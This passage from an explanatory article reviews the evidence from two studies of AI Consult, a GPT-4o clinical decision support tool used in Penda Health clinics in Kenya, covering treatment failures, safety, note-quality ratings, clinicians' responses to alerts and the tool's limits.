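Only 196 patients in the trial had a treatment failure. The researchers had planned for a large effect, a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, so the tool probably didn't make failures much more common, and it may have prevented some.

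Detecting a smaller benefit, such as a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, would take a much larger trial of roughly 35,000 patients under the same planning assumptions. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Mateen, one of the trial's authors, estimates that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. The researchers decided not to extend the trial.

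Missing patients also matter more when failures are rare. The researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the control group. Even if treatment had failed for 10% of them, this would have added only about six failures to the tool group and three to the control group.

The evidence on safety is similarly limited. Patients had 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Even if the reviewers were right, finding no serious harm from the tool among 4,693 patients rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,600. Penda's clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day, so a rate somewhat below that limit could still mean a serious harm every few days.

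### Better notes and neglected alerts

Process measures, which describe the care clinicians provide, gave clearer results than patient outcomes. Six Kenyan family physicians rated the records of 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it for the diagnosis, 1.68 times for the completeness of the notes and 1.71 times for the treatment plan, all statistically significant differences.

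However, these ratings came from the written record, and clinical officers could copy the model's suggestions into it. A fuller note may reflect a more careful examination or only more complete writing. Measures that depended less on the quality of the notes mostly did not improve. The tool made no clear difference to whether patients with fever received antibiotics appropriately, or to the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. Antibiotic costs fell by an average of 15 cents per patient, more than the cost of running the model, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

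The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the kind a clinician must acknowledge before continuing. They rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly so in 42.4%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians judged 71.6% of these responses unjustified.

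Unlike the physicians in the trials with planted errors, who often followed wrong advice, these clinical officers often failed to act fully on good advice. Outright refusal explains only part of this. They rejected 232 alerts completely, but the reviewers criticized 716 responses, so in at least 289 of those the clinical officer must have followed some of the advice and left out the rest.

Some of those decisions may have been better than they looked. A patient may have been unable to pay for a test, or the clinical officer may have noticed something and not written it in the notes. If nobody recorded the reason, the reviewers could not take it into account.

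The review of red alerts also can't show how many errors the tool missed. Counting those would require a similar review of visits marked green, where the clinician gets no prompt to look again.

### Fewer errors without a measured gain for patients

An earlier study of the same tool found the same pattern. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult at 15 Penda clinics. Independent physicians who rated visit records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. But in follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

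OpenAI employees co-wrote that study. OpenAI also gave Penda Health computing credits and technical advice for developing AI Consult, but it took no part in designing or analyzing the later trial, so that trial is the more independent test of the tool.

The two sets of results are compatible because most errors that reviewers found did not lead to a bad outcome that the follow-up could detect. According to Korom and colleagues, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error per 18 visits, or 5.5 per 100. If that was a 16% reduction, about 35% of visits without the tool contained a diagnostic error. The same calculation gives about 55% for treatment errors. Yet only about 4% of patients said they were not feeling better. Many patients in primary care have infections that clear up regardless of the diagnosis or treatment the clinician records.

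If one diagnostic error in 50 leads to a treatment failure within 14 days, preventing 5.5 errors per 100 visits would prevent about 1.1 failures per 1,000 patients and lower the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.9%. A trial would need about half a million patients to detect that difference, even before allowing for differences between clinicians. The existing trial was too small to detect this benefit, which could still be worth four cents per patient.

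Two weeks is also too short for some benefits to appear. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Without the alert, the cold would probably still have cleared up within days, and a follow-up call might have recorded a successful visit. One case can't show how often a 14-day outcome misses a benefit like this.

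The ratings may exaggerate the improvement in care. In the 2025 study, history-taking errors fell the most, by 32%, and these are the errors that better note-taking can most easily remove. Treatment errors fell by 13% when physicians rated the visits and by 22% when GPT-4.1 did. If the tool tends to write the kind of notes that the rating model scores highly, part of the measured gain may be agreement between models. Hospitals should therefore be cautious about using one model to judge whether another has improved care.

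How much patients can gain also depends on how clinicians use the tool. Korom and colleagues found a larger effect after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use it. Over the study, the share of visits that initially got a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid some errors before the tool flagged them. Even 35% is a lot for a clinician who may see five or six patients an hour. In the later trial, clinical officers fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts that physicians reviewed, so the result reflects how they used the tool as well as the quality of its advice.

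### What AI Consult still lacked

Neither account of AI Consult describes a confidence bound or a perturbation test. The colors indicate how serious a problem seems to be, and a green mark comes with no stated limit on how often the tool misses a dangerous error. The model often received the clinician's diagnosis before commenting on it, and in tests by Lopez and colleagues, a wrong diagnosis easily swayed GPT-4o.

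Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because clinicians need the advice before they explain the next steps to the patient. Running each check 20 times could delay the advice unless the runs were done in parallel. It would also raise the cost from 4 cents to about 80 cents per patient, far more than the 15 cents saved on antibiotics. A hospital with a similar budget might reserve repeated runs for visits where a missed diagnosis would be most dangerous.

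Testing on past cases would be easier. The trial's researchers have published the full prompt and promised to release the clinical officers' notes, the model's responses and the patients' outcomes within 12 months of publication. With these records, other researchers could change one finding in a real note and see whether the alert changes, or measure how often a green mark preceded a treatment failure. They could also run newer models on the same notes, though that would not show whether clinical officers would have acted on the advice.
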